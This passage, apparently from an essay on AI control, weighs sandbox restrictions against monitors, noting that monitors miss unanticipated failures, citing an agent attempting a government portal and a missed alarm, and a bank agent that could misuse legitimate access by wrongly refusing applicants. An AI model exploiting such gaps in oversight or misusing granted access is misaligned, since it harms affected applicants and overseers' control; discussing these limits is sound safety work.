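This reply is only partly convincing. An agent without internet access can't enter a government portal, even if nobody foresaw that it would try, whereas monitors often miss failures that nobody described in advance, as Dubey's alarm did. But restrictions can't prevent misuse of access that an agent needs for its work. The bank's agent has to read credit histories and refuse some applicants, and a sandbox that lets it do this can't stop it from refusing the wrong ones.
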